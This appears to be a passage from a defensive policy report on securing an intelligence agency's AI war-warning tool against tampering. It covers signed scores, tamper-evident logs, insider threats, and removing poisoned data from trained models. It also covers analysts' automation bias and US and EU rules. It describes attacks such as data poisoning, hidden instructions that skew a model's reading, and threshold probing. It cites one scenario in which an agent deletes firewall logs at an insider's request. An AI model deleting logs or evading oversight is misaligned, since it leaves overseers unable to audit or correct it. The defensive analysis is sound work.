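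AI agents need tighter limits than staff. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written by Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) with the NSA, CISA, the NCSC and others, recommends using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Warning of a war meets neither condition, so an agency that uses agents for it anyway should at least follow the guide's advice that agents must not change their own permissions or decide which actions need human approval. In one of the guide's invented scenarios, a malicious insider asks an agent to install a security patch and "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it to.

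### What a signature proves

The agency can protect a score by signing it as soon as the model produces it. The signed record would contain the score, the time, a message number, and hashes of the model, the settings and the inputs. The private key should stay inside a hardware security module, a device that signs data without revealing the key. If someone changes the score from 0.58 to 0.31 on the way to the analyst, the signature check fails.

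A valid signature proves that someone with access to the key signed exactly that record, but not that the field hospital exists or that the model is free of backdoors. If a hidden instruction makes the reader record the hospital as flood relief and the score falls to 0.42, the device will still sign that score.

An intruder who controls the scorer's computer might also get the device to sign a forged alert without stealing the key. ASD's ACSC recommends requiring agents to prove they are running the expected, unmodified code. The signing device could require the same proof from the scorer.

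Numbering and timestamping signed messages helps analysts notice when one is missing or when an intruder has resent yesterday's reassuring one, which signatures alone don't reveal. An analyst who receives messages 411 and 413 knows that 412 is missing. But if the intruder blocks everything after 411, the analyst sees no gap. The tool should therefore send a signed message every hour, even if nothing has changed, so that an analyst who receives nothing for two hours knows to investigate.

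People also edit warnings. For training data, the NSA (2025) recommends signing the original and having each person who revises it sign the revision. The same practice would work for a warning, with the drafting software signing its draft, the analyst signing the edited version and the supervisor signing the final one. Anyone could then see who had changed "preparing for casualties" to "holding an exercise", but would still have to ask whether the change was justified.

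A compromised dashboard can display a green tick beside a forged score. At least one person should check signatures on a separate device.

### Logs that reveal changes

A log is harder to alter secretly if each entry contains the hash of the one before it, as in the chain of satellite images that Crosby and Brenning proposed. An intruder who controls the log could still change an entry and recalculate every later hash, so the agency should send the newest hash each hour to a system run by another department. The intruder could then change at most the last hour of entries without being noticed.

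The NSA recommends keeping backups that nobody can change, especially of logs. ASD's ACSC adds that agents should have no write access to logs and that a person should review any request to delete them.

A log can be complete and unaltered but still mislead investigators. If an intruder uses an analyst's stolen password, the log shows the analyst's name. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025), a study led by Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, identifies such impersonation as a threat to systems that rely on people to supervise AI. It also covers bribery and coercion, in which the employee does make the logged change.

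The agency can use a separate system to send each employee a daily list of changes made under their name. This would expose a stolen password but not a bribed employee. For bribery and coercion, Ditz and colleagues recommend training, rules on disclosing conflicts of interest and a secure way for staff to report threats. They worked from a general model of human oversight, so they didn't test how well these measures work.

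### Moving warnings between networks and people

The border tool collects articles from the internet but delivers its warnings on a classified network. A one-way link, often called a data diode, can let articles in and nothing out, so an intruder on the public side can't use the link to read the scores. Since the receiver can't send back confirmation that a file arrived, the sender has to number the files and the receiver has to check for gaps.

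NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) cautions against relying on a single device between two networks and recommends working out the risks in each flow of data. The approach uses a series of steps to build confidence in the data as it moves, according to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*. For the border tool, software could convert each article to plain text, which removes any hidden program code. It could then check the article's length and format after it crosses the link, but a false story would still get through.

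Agencies buying a new system should ask which version of the NCSC's advice the supplier followed. *Regulatory Outlook*, a bulletin from the law firm Osborne Clarke, notes that six new design principles have replaced the older ones for new systems.

Warnings also need a second delivery route. When the tool issues an alert, a duty officer could telephone the recipient's office and read out the message number, score and time from a display on a separate network. If the main message shows 0.31 and the officer reads out 0.58, both offices know something is wrong. This would also meet the earlier requirement that a change to a score show up on a system the intruder can't reach. The second route fails as a safeguard if both routes depend on the same login system, since one intruder could then disable both.

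### Insiders, probing and stolen indicators

An insider may know which changes the agency checks. *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial* (Graves, 2026) describes how Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow for more than two decades while working in FBI counterintelligence. The FBI identified him with evidence from a Russian source after routine monitoring had failed. Aldrich Ames of the CIA passed polygraph tests while living far beyond his known income. Kim Philby spied for the Soviet Union while running the section of Britain's MI6 that worked against Soviet intelligence, so he could see what his colleagues suspected.

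Philby's case is the closest parallel to protecting a warning tool. Someone who maintains the tool and also investigates its unexplained errors could explain away evidence of their own tampering, so the agency should give these jobs to different people.

Graves would apply similar scrutiny to AI agents because they too have trusted access and are hard to inspect. A model would need new checks as its role and the threats change, much as staff with security clearances do.

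A rival can also study the tool from outside. The neighbour could send 64 lorries towards the border and watch whether the other country cancels leave or moves a satellite. It could then try 96 if nothing happens, or 32 if something does. Each trial halves the remaining range, so seven trials could find the threshold for a reaction among 128 possible numbers. In practice this would be slow and unreliable, since other events can cause the same reaction. With a stolen copy of the model, the neighbour could test thousands of invented reports in an hour. Smith and Ingram describe published methods that find the boundary between two of a model's answers with very few queries.

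The NSA recommends watching for repetitive inputs and setting up alerts for attempts to learn from a system's responses. The agency running the tool can also make knowing the threshold less useful by having analysts examine a random sample of the days that score below it. If they examine 20% of those days, a ten-day build-up that stays below the threshold has an 89% chance of being examined at least once (1 − 0.8^10).

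A rival that stole the list of indicators would know what to hide. In 1983 Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London spying for Britain, gave MI6 the KGB's list of signs that NATO was preparing a nuclear attack, which included lit windows in government offices and blood donor drives. Britain learned how frightened Soviet leaders were, but a state planning an attack could have used the list to avoid showing those signs.

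If the neighbour had the border tool's list of indicators, it could prepare beds in an ordinary civilian hospital instead of putting up a field hospital, but it would find it much harder to attack without moving fuel and ammunition. The agency should therefore give more weight to indicators that are hard to avoid, and keep those weights separate from the list. It can also give each team a slightly different copy of the list, so that it can trace a leaked copy to its source. After a break-in like the one in November 2026, it would be safest to assume that the intruders have the list and start watching for substitutes.

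### Recovering a compromised tool

Once the agency has good evidence of tampering, it could recover in seven steps.

1. **Isolate the tool.** Cut its network connections but leave the computers on, because switching them off erases evidence in their memory.
2. **Preserve the evidence.** Copy the memory, disks, logs, model and settings, then hash the copies and store them elsewhere.
3. **Switch to a fallback.** Analysts could work through a short printed list of indicators, using sources that don't pass through the tool.
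4. **Find the last trusted version.** It must date from before the tampering began, which may be long before anyone noticed.
5. **Rebuild.** Install that version on clean computers with new passwords and signing keys.
6. **Rerun past outputs.** Recalculate every score that the tampering could have affected.
7. **Correct the reports.** Tell everyone who received an affected report what has changed.

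The first five steps are ordinary computer security. The NSA recommends being able to cut all incoming connections in a major incident and return to the "last known good state". The *Agentic AI addendum introduction*, a standard from Australia's Digital Transformation Agency, also calls for ways to shut a system down quickly and secure its logs and data. The last two steps matter more to an intelligence agency than to most businesses because, as Graves points out, an intelligence estimate can't be recalled the way a model can be patched.

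During a crisis the agency should start the fallback before it isolates the tool. The intruder may have left obvious traces to make the agency switch off its own warning system. Analysts should practise with the fallback every month, because they will need it at short notice.

Finding the last trusted version can be difficult because the newest backup may contain the same tampering. Investigators therefore have to work backwards through the archive, checking hashes and rescoring the reference set with each version. NCSC-NZ's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning Supply chain risks and mitigations* warns that such comparisons are invalid if someone has corrupted the reference data too.

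Investigators can also look for indicators of compromise, which are traces of known attacks, such as the hash of a malicious file. Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, propose collecting these indicators for AI models and data. They found gaps and quality problems in existing public sources, one of which listed only 40 vulnerabilities. Finding no match in such a small collection is weak evidence that a model is clean.

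### Tracing 40 days of corrupted data

In this invented example, the border tool scores 12 districts a day and uses a commercial road-traffic feed for four of them. On 10 April, a satellite picture shows a convoy on a road where the feed recorded no lorries. The supplier discovers that an intruder has been deleting records of night-time lorries from the feed for the 40 days since 1 March.

The tool produced 480 scores in that time (12 × 40). If the agency stored the provenance of each score, it can search for those based on the feed and will find 160 (4 × 40). It can also see from the records that on 20 March it began using a scoring model retrained on data that included 19 days of the corrupted feed. Every score from then on is suspect, including those for the eight districts that don't use the feed. That adds 168 scores (8 × 21), for a total of 328 suspect scores.

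The agency recalculates those 328 scores with the old model and without the feed. Five rise above the alert threshold of 0.5, which means the tool missed five alerts, and one falls below it. Of the 60 reports that analysts wrote in the period, 18 used at least one of the 328 scores, and four relied on one of the six that crossed the threshold. The agency corrects those four reports, looks for later reports that cite them, and checks whether smaller changes in the scores affect the other 14.

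Without stored provenance, the agency can't separate the affected scores from the others.

| | With stored provenance | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the corruption | Confirmed by comparing saved copies of the feed with the supplier's backups | The agency has to take the supplier's word for it |
| Suspect scores | 328 | All 480 |
| Scores it can rerun | All 328 | Only those whose inputs somebody happened to keep |
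| Reports to review | 18 | All 60 |
| Review time, at four hours a report | 72 hours | 240 hours |

Provenance records are only useful here if the agency keeps the inputs as well as their hashes, along with every version of the model and settings. Storing all this is expensive, but the agency can't recover a news page if the site has changed or deleted it.

If the supplier's backups are intact, the agency should run the scores again with the original data, because leaving out the feed doesn't show how an accurate feed would have affected them. Drafts from a language model are harder to compare because, as ASD's ACSC notes, agents can act differently even when the prompts appear identical. The agency can redraft some unaffected reports to see how much the wording normally varies.

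A rerun won't reveal all of the damage. An analyst who saw low scores for 40 days may have described the neighbour as calm in a report that cites no score. The agency should use the dashboard's access log to find everyone who saw the scores and ask them to reconsider what they wrote.

### Removing poison from a trained model

The agency can easily remove the corrupted feed's data from a database by deleting every row that came from the feed between 1 March and 9 April, which leaves the other rows unchanged. The data can't be removed from a trained model this way, because every training example adjusts the same parameters and each adjustment depends on the ones before it.

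A model with a single parameter shows why an agency can't remove a poisoned example's influence by subtracting the change it made. Suppose the parameter starts at 0 and each training example moves it halfway towards that example's value. A poisoned example with a value of 10 moves it to 5, and then a genuine example with a value of 4 moves it to 4.5. Subtracting the 5 that the poisoned example added gives −0.5, but the parameter would be 2 if the model had seen only the genuine example. To get 2, the agency has to reset the parameter to 0 and repeat the training on the genuine example. Repeating the later training of a large language model would cost far too much.

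The agency can avoid most of this work if it saved a copy of the model from before the poisoning. For the border tool's small scoring model, it can restore the version it was using on 19 March and retrain that version on clean records. Restoring a saved copy doesn't help if the poison was in the text a supplier originally used to train the language model, since every saved copy may be affected.

Adding more clean data is not a reliable substitute. The NSA's guidance on AI data suggests outnumbering a small number of poisoned examples with genuine ones, but notes that this works only during training, not on a finished model. NCSC-NZ reports that removing parts of a model or training it further can reduce some kinds of poisoning, but often makes the model perform worse. The experiments on backdoors showed that some survive several rounds of further training.

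Training separate models on separate slices of the data, as in Deep Partition Aggregation, makes removal easier because the agency has to retrain only the models whose slices contained poison. In the example, the corrupted feed affected 76 training records, one for each of four districts on 19 days. Assigning records to 101 slices by hash would scatter those 76 across about 54 slices, so the agency would have to retrain about half of the models. If it put everything from one supplier in the same slice, it would have to retrain only one model, but each model would learn from a narrower range of evidence.

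Whichever method it uses, the agency should keep the fallback running until the rebuilt tool has passed its replays and red-team tests again.

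## Checking a warning that may have been manipulated

None of these defences is complete, so a working tool will eventually send an alert that may rest on planted evidence. An analyst may have only a few hours to decide how much to trust it. Suppose the border tool's score for one province rises overnight from 0.31 to 0.58 and triggers an alert. The main new item is a report of a field hospital beside a rail junction.

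### From alert to assessment

The analyst should start with the original articles and images, because the tool's summary may repeat a planted claim as fact. The analyst should then rescore the province with one source removed at a time. If removing the hospital report lowers the score to 0.44, but removing any other single source leaves it above 0.5, the alert depends on that report and the analyst should check it first.

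A colleague who hasn't seen the score should read the same material and write down a separate estimate. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a CETaS study commissioned by two British intelligence bodies, warns that a first AI-generated finding can anchor later judgments. Decision-makers may go on fearing an imminent attack even after human analysts have judged the risk lower.

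The analyst should then ask who gains if the government believes the alert, and who gains if it doesn't. The neighbour might want to watch the country's reserves assemble, or a third state might want a clash. But a state that would benefit from deceiving the government isn't necessarily doing so. In 1941 Stalin dismissed accurate British warnings of a German invasion because he suspected Britain of trying to draw the Soviet Union into the war.

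Evidence that the rival couldn't easily control is more useful than another news story. The best evidence is activity that the rival doesn't know anyone is watching, or that would take almost as many resources to fake as to carry out. For example, if civilian hospitals in three cities are postponing operations because the rival's army has taken their blood supplies, the rival is disrupting its own medical care, whatever its purpose.

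C. Anthony Pfaff's US Army War College monograph *Fighting with Data* (2026) gives a hypothetical example of this kind of search. An AI system flags a group of armoured vehicles as oddly scattered. Soldiers suspect a feint, or a screen for something valuable such as air defences, and use the same system to look for radio signals and supply vehicles that would fit each explanation. An analyst who suspects tampering should use a different system for this step, or none.

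### Competing hypotheses

The best-known way to compare explanations is analysis of competing hypotheses, which Richards Heuer described in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), a collection of articles first written for CIA analysts. The analyst lists every plausible explanation and all the important evidence in a table, then takes the evidence one item at a time and checks whether it fits each explanation. An item that fits them all can't help to choose between them, so the analyst discards it.

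Heuer's method has analysts try to disprove explanations and favour the one with the least evidence against it, rather than the one with the most evidence for it. They then check whether the conclusion would still hold if a key piece of evidence were wrong, report how likely each explanation is, and list future events that would change the assessment.

Here is a table for the border alert, with invented evidence.

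| Evidence | Attack | Exercise | Staged to cause a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A field hospital stands beside the junction | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Fuel trains arrive at night, unannounced | Fits | Neutral | Against |
| Officials invite reporters to film the tents | Against | Fits | Fits |
| A nurse posts that the army has taken civilian blood supplies | Fits | Against | Against |
| Reservists have no date for going home | Fits | Against | Neutral |

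The hospital evidence triggered the alert but doesn't affect the ranking. An attack has one piece of evidence against it and the other explanations have two each, so the method ranks an attack as most likely. But if the nurse's post is false, each explanation has one piece of evidence against it. The ranking depends on a social media account that a rival could have created in five minutes, so the most urgent task is to find out whether the nurse exists.

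Deception needs special treatment in such a table. In his chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer distinguishes a disproved explanation from one that merely lacks support. Analysts often reject deception because they see no sign of it, but a competent deceiver leaves few signs, so Heuer advises keeping the possibility open. However, a suspicious analyst can then explain away any evidence as part of the deception.

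Deception checklists are meant to make such suspicion more specific. The Mind Collection's *Deception Detection* credits the former intelligence analyst Randy Pherson with a set of four, which lead to questions like these:

- Motive, opportunity and means (MOM): would the rival gain from deceiving the agency, and is it able to?
- Past opposition practices (POP): has the rival used this kind of deception before?
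- Manipulability of sources (MOSES): could the rival control or mislead this source?
- Evaluation of evidence (EVE): does the item agree with evidence from elsewhere?

For a hostile neighbour with a capable army, the questions about motive and past practice will have much the same answers every day, so they can't help an analyst tell a staged alert from a genuine one. The questions about sources and evidence deserve most of the analyst's time because their answers change with each alert.

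No published experiment appears to have tested whether these checklists help analysts catch a deception. Speakers at a US National Academies workshop similarly complained that other behavioural techniques offered to intelligence agencies had never been carefully evaluated in the field.

### Whether the method improves judgement

Researchers have tested Heuer's method more thoroughly, with disappointing results. For *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) recruited 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. They randomly chose half the analysts to receive half a day's training in the method and told them to use it. The rest worked however they liked.

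The analysts had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They received 12 facts about him, such as his age group and language, along with how common each was in each tribe and each tribe's share of the population. If the facts were independent, Bayes' rule gave the most likely tribe a probability of 46%.

| What the analysts did | Used the method | Did not |
|---|---|---|
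| Chose the likeliest tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Identified all 12 facts as relevant | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well the facts separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Tested how sensitive the conclusion was | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

The method made analysts more thorough but no more accurate, and neither group did much better than the 25% expected from guessing. With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a real difference of 20 percentage points. Only five of the 25 trained analysts followed the rule of counting only the evidence against each tribe, so the experiment tested a half-day course more than the method as Heuer designed it.

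Heuer's method has no step for asking how common each explanation was to begin with, which is a serious flaw for warning. The table for the border alert ranks an attack above an exercise, even though armies hold exercises every year and rarely attack. An analyst can correct for this by starting from the usual rate of attacks and updating it with Bayes' rule, and can keep the table as a record of the reasoning.

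The experiment also provides little evidence about deception, because the captured man had taken a truth serum and all the facts about him were correct. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2023) notes that earlier evaluations of the method had all assumed perfectly accurate evidence, which an agency that suspects tampering can't do.

Dhami and colleagues point to alternatives with better evidence that they reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. In one, people imagine how they would have reacted if the same evidence had pointed the other way. Another is a training game that reduced the bias for at least two months after a single session. This evidence does not show that either technique would enable analysts to detect a planted report.

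### Trusting a machine too much or too little

Even a well-designed check fails if the analyst simply accepts the score. Automation bias, or undue trust in a machine's advice, leads people to follow wrong advice or to fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) warn in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that this bias can lead even knowledgeable users to make obvious errors. Their case studies include US Army and Navy air defence.

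There is little experimental evidence on national-security staff. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) describe their study, *What is Human in Judgment?*, as the first direct experiment on automation bias in a military population. They compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, drawn from Horowitz and Kahn's (2023) experiment on 9,000 adults in nine countries.

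Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right and whether to describe the adviser as thoroughly tested or still in training.

In the easier rounds, participants could check the answer for themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI system's advice in 3.9% of the rounds where they received it, compared with 9.0% for the public. These percentages understate the problem because they include rounds in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated error rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public, adjusted for skill, age, sex and knowledge of AI.

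Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of rounds and the public in 45.1%, and interpret this as distrust of algorithms. That interpretation is doubtful because the "rejections" probably include many rounds in which a cadet had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. The calculation uses 516 cadet rounds, which is about the total number of easier rounds with AI advice.

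Excessive distrust is still dangerous. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification.

A rival could also exploit the cadets' good judgement. The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of rounds when they believed the adviser was thoroughly tested and in 4.6% when they didn't, while the description of its testing made almost no difference to the public. Paying attention to test results is sensible if they are true, but a rival that could falsify a warning tool's test record might mislead careful users more than careless ones.

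These results need caution because the cadets were volunteers who earned a small amount of course credit, and none was a working intelligence analyst. They also took part in 2025, three years after the public group, when AI was more familiar. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The experiment also could not measure failures to act when a machine raised no alarm, the mistake a rival planning a surprise attack would most like to cause.

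An agency can measure both mistakes during its red-team exercises. It could give 40 analysts the same reports and show half of them the tool's true score of 0.58 and the other half a falsified 0.31. If the first group's average estimate of the chance of attack is much higher, the analysts are relying on the score more than on the reports. In other rounds, the agency could withhold the tool's warnings while the reports grow more alarming and measure how long it takes anyone to object.

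Disputing a score should take no more clicks than accepting it. The International AI Safety Report (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's labels and were less likely to correct its mistakes when a correction took extra effort. Reviewers also find it harder to stay vigilant when a tool has a good record. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied.

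### Telling decision-makers how far to trust an alert

Unlike an overtrusting analyst, the people who receive a warning may trust it too little. Hughes and colleagues interviewed 30 people, mostly from the British government, and ran an exercise in which 16 senior officials considered invented AI findings about a threat to an election. The officials scrutinised these findings much more than they normally would other intelligence. They trusted AI more to identify events than to explain what caused them. They considered an AI finding a good reason to investigate, but not enough on its own to justify high-stakes action.

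The officials' knowledge of AI varied widely, and those who knew about it dominated the discussion. One of the others admitted knowing too little about it to decide with any confidence. Hughes and colleagues therefore recommend a plain-language assessment for everyone, technical details for those who ask, and short optional briefings from experts just before major decisions.

They also suggest that analysts simplify the technical details by reducing measures such as error rates to two ratings, one for the model's accuracy and one for its past consistency. Analysts would then combine these into a single rating of statistical confidence, which would help them choose the standard British terms for probability and analytical confidence.

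This would work well for ordinary errors, but the study explicitly excluded tampering. A tool with an excellent record would receive a high rating even when an intruder had lowered its score. The exercise also recorded what officials said they wanted, but didn't test whether a different presentation would have led to better decisions.

A warning should therefore describe the risk of manipulation separately from the risk of attack. The border alert might put the chance of an attack in the next month at about 3%, with low confidence because the case rests on two independent sources. On a separate line, analysts could write that checks had found no change to the tool or its settings, but that the neighbour could have staged the hospital. It would also help to list what would change the assessment, such as proof that the nurse is real. A minister can understand this without knowing how the model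 works.

### Comparing several models

A common proposal is to compare the outputs of several models. In a June 2026 article in a CIA journal, Debora Pfaff of the US National Intelligence University recommends using multiple models along with human judgement so that analysts don't all converge on the same answer. Balakrishnan and colleagues propose training a suite of models on different types of data and treating each output as one data point for an analyst, not as finished intelligence.

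The benefit of using several tools depends on whether they fail independently. If each of three tools misses 20% of attacks and their mistakes are unrelated, all three will miss only 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). Now suppose all three rely on one news feed, and a rival corrupts it before 10% of attacks, causing every tool to miss them. If all three still miss 0.8% of the other 90%, they will miss about 10.7% of attacks in total (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008).

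| Arrangement | Attacks that every tool misses |
|---|---|
| Three tools, with unrelated mistakes | 0.8% |
| One tool, using the feed | 28% |
| Three tools, all using the feed | 10.7% |
| Four tools, all using the feed | 10.1% |
| Three tools, one with a separate source | 2.7% |

Three tools are still much better than one, but adding a fourth that uses the same feed achieves almost nothing. Moving one of the three to a separate source removes about three-quarters of the remaining misses. Before buying another tool, an agency should list what its current ones share, including news feeds, translation software, satellite suppliers and underlying language models.

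The figures also apply only if analysts respond whenever any of the tools raises an alert. If each tool independently gives a false alarm in 5% of quiet months, there will be at least one false alarm in about 14% of quiet months, and a rival that wants to cause one has to fool only one tool. Requiring two of the three tools to agree would cut false alarms to about 0.7%, but it would raise missed attacks from 0.8% to 10.4%, even without a corrupted feed.

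A sensible compromise is to investigate whenever the tools disagree, without treating agreement as proof that they are right. If two tools give the province 0.58 and 0.61 and a third gives it 0.22, an analyst can ask which source the third one lacks. If all three give it 0.22, they may all be relying on the same silenced newspapers.

### How RYAN alarmed its own operators

A warning system can also mislead its owners when no rival has manipulated it. In 1981 the KGB, under Yuri Andropov, began RYAN, an intelligence programme to detect preparations for a Western nuclear attack. Moscow sent KGB officers stationed abroad lists of signs to look for. Oleg Gordievsky gave one of these lists to MI6.

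Gordievsky later said that KGB officers in London didn't believe an attack was coming. They reported alarming signs anyway because Moscow had asked for them and their careers depended on satisfying it. The reports made Moscow more worried, so it asked for more. The programme also used a KGB computer model that, according to a 1990 US government review, compared Soviet and American power using about 40,000 weighted factors.

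Historians disagree about how dangerous this was. Popular accounts say that Able Archer, a NATO exercise in November 1983, almost set off a nuclear war, while the historian Simon Miles argues that the danger was much smaller. Much of the story of the London reports also comes from Gordievsky, who was by then working for Britain. But the way the reports fed Moscow's fears doesn't depend on how close the two sides came to war.

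The border tool could develop the same problem. Suppose two people normally carry out 20 searches a week for field hospitals and find two possible cases. After an alert, the agency assigns ten people, who carry out 100 searches a week and find ten. The proportion is still 10%, so the increase comes from the extra searching. A tool that counts only the reported cases would record a fivefold increase, raise its score and prompt an even larger search.

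To prevent this, collectors should record the searches that find nothing, and the tool should use the proportion of searches that succeed. It should also label reports collected in response to an alert, so analysts can recalculate the score without them. Managers need to value reports that everything looks normal, or their staff will stop sending them.

### Acting when tampering is likely

In the end, someone has to decide whether to act on the warning. Suppose precautions cost 1 unit and would avert a loss of 50 units if an attack came. The expected saving is 50 units times the chance of attack, so the precautions are worthwhile if that chance is above 2%.

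If analysts accept a report of a field hospital at face value, their estimate of the chance of attack rises from 1% to 2.9%, as calculated earlier. The expected saving is then 1.45, so the government should act. If they think the neighbour often plants such reports, their estimate rises only to 1.6%. The expected saving is then 0.8, so the government should do nothing.

A rival that is about to attack can therefore gain by making a true warning look suspect. It could publish a few crude fakes of the hospital, spread a rumour that the tents are empty, or leave obvious traces of a break-in. These tactics take little effort and don't require hiding the hospital or actually breaking into a computer. The better an agency understands deception, the more likely it is to respond by discounting the real evidence.

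Analysts also need evidence for suspecting that a report was planted. The figure of 1.6% assumed that the neighbour plants a report in 30% of the cases where none would otherwise have appeared. The decision changes when that rate passes about 16%, so analysts only have to judge whether planting is more or less common than that, and explain why. If a burst of fake reports is more likely before an attack than at other times, discovering such a burst should raise the estimated probability of an attack.

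Standard wording can hide the difference between 2.9% and 1.6%. Britain's official probability scale uses "remote chance" for anything up to about 5%, which covers both. When a high-stakes decision depends on such small probabilities, the warning should include the numbers and how much of the difference comes from suspected planting.

A quick check may be worth more than further argument. On the same assumptions, there is a 46% chance that the hospital report is genuine. If a check confirmed this, the estimate would return to 2.9% and the government would take precautions. If it showed that the neighbour had planted the report, the estimate would fall to about 0.5% and the government could safely wait. The check would cut the expected cost from 0.81 to about 0.60, so it would be worth paying up to about 0.2 for it, a fifth of the cost of the precautions. A commercial satellite image would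 cost far less, and would be worth buying if it arrived in time and could settle the question.

The government can also take smaller steps while it waits. Suppose cancelling leave causes a loss of 0.1 and would reduce the loss from an attack by 10. It is then worthwhile if the chance of attack is above 1%, so even the lower estimate justifies it. Steps like this are easy to reverse, and they reveal much less to a rival than a full mobilisation would.

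Officials should agree on these steps before a crisis, because a rival will try to create doubt when there is least time to resolve it. One possible rule would let officials scale back their response to an alert if they suspect tampering, but not cancel it until someone has independently checked the evidence. If nobody has done so within six hours, a minister would decide, after being given both estimates and the reasons for the suspicion.

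## Government rules, supplier contracts and agreements between states

An analyst can insist on a second source, but it takes a law, a directive or a contract to make a supplier disclose how it trained a model or to make another department report a break-in. No published rule in the United States, Britain, the European Union or Israel appears to specify how much tampering a warning tool must withstand. Existing rules cover parts of the problem, and some are only advice.

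### Duties and advice in the United States

The main American directive is the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June 2026. It replaced NSM-25, the Biden administration's memorandum on AI in national security, and its accompanying guidance.

NSPM-11 directs agencies to adopt commercial AI quickly and to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company or adversary can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. An agency can require this of a company by contract, but it can't prove that a rival is unable to interfere with the system. The practical effect therefore depends on follow-up rules. A policy for governing AI in national security systems was due by 3 September, and baseline security practices and standard testing methods were due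 for review by 3 October. None of these appears to be public as of early December, though some may be classified.

A week later, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) changed the cybersecurity rules for national security systems, which by law include computer systems used for intelligence. It rescinded directives from 1990 and 2022. Agencies must now obey the Committee on National Security Systems, a small group of senior officials, and meet at least civilian cybersecurity standards unless the committee decides otherwise. The NSA's director can issue emergency directives, even for a system that a contractor runs for an agency. If intruders were changing alert thresholds at several agencies, the director could use such a directive to order a fix quickly.

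NSPM-12 also calls for new rules on reporting incidents, in three stages of up to 60 days each. If every stage took the full time, agencies would have until 9 December 2026 to update their policies, so the reporting duty may not yet apply at every agency.

A president can revoke both memoranda, but a statute is harder to undo. The U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) requires the head of each intelligence agency to track how well the agency's AI performs, including its safety and trustworthiness. It also requires a senior official to give agencies model contract terms, which they only have to consider. The NSA has to publish guidance on protecting AI from theft and sabotage, but other agencies don't have to follow it.

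Other parts of the act apply to the Pentagon, which includes the NSA and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency but not the CIA. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) describes a required security policy that covers all the Pentagon's AI and must address data poisoning. The act also stops the Pentagon from closing certain red teams without a formal certification to Congress. It bans AI from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with waivers for purposes such as research and counterintelligence. The ban does not keep poisoned web pages out of an American model's training data.

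One provision might restrict the rating of sources. The Congressional Research Service says it changes a rule on military recruiting contracts and is meant to stop the Pentagon from rating news outlets for accuracy or buying such ratings. It probably doesn't affect analysts who grade their sources, but a defence agency should check whether it applies before buying a commercial rating service.

| Rule | Whom it binds | What it requires | Force |
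|---|---|---|---|
| NSPM-11 | National security agencies | Testing, and control over changes to AI systems | Binding until a president revokes it |
| NSPM-12 | Agencies with national security systems | Minimum cybersecurity and incident reporting | Binding, but new reporting rules may be incomplete |
| 2026 act, section 1512 | The Pentagon | A security policy that covers data poisoning | Binding |
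| 2026 act, section 6601 | The NSA | Guidance on theft and sabotage of AI | The NSA must publish it, but others may ignore it |
| 2026 act, section 6602 | Intelligence agencies | Tracking the performance of AI | Binding |
| Model contract terms under section 6602 | Intelligence agencies | Considering the terms | Advice |

Congress is considering further rules. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) describes a bill that would order a review of how agencies label intelligence that AI has generated or modified. An analyst who saw such a label would know to look for the original. The bill would also create a task force on warning of a Chinese attack on Taiwan and fund research on how hostile AI systems might interact with American ones. It would bar intelligence staff from using secret information on betting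 markets, which would remove one private motive for tampering with a record. According to ExecutiveGov's *House FY2027 Intelligence Authorization Act Focuses on AI, Oversight and OSINT*, the House version would write the NSA's AI Security Center into law. Both bills were still proposals when the Senate committee reported its version in August.

### Exemptions in Europe, Britain and Israel

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether a government or a company runs them. The border tool in the earlier example would be exempt. The language model it uses might still be covered, because a company that sells a general-purpose model on the European market has duties under the Act whoever its customers are. The company must document how it trained the model and publish a summary of the training data. For the most capable models,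 it must also run adversarial tests and report serious incidents to regulators. An agency can ask the company for the same information, but needs a contract to guarantee access.

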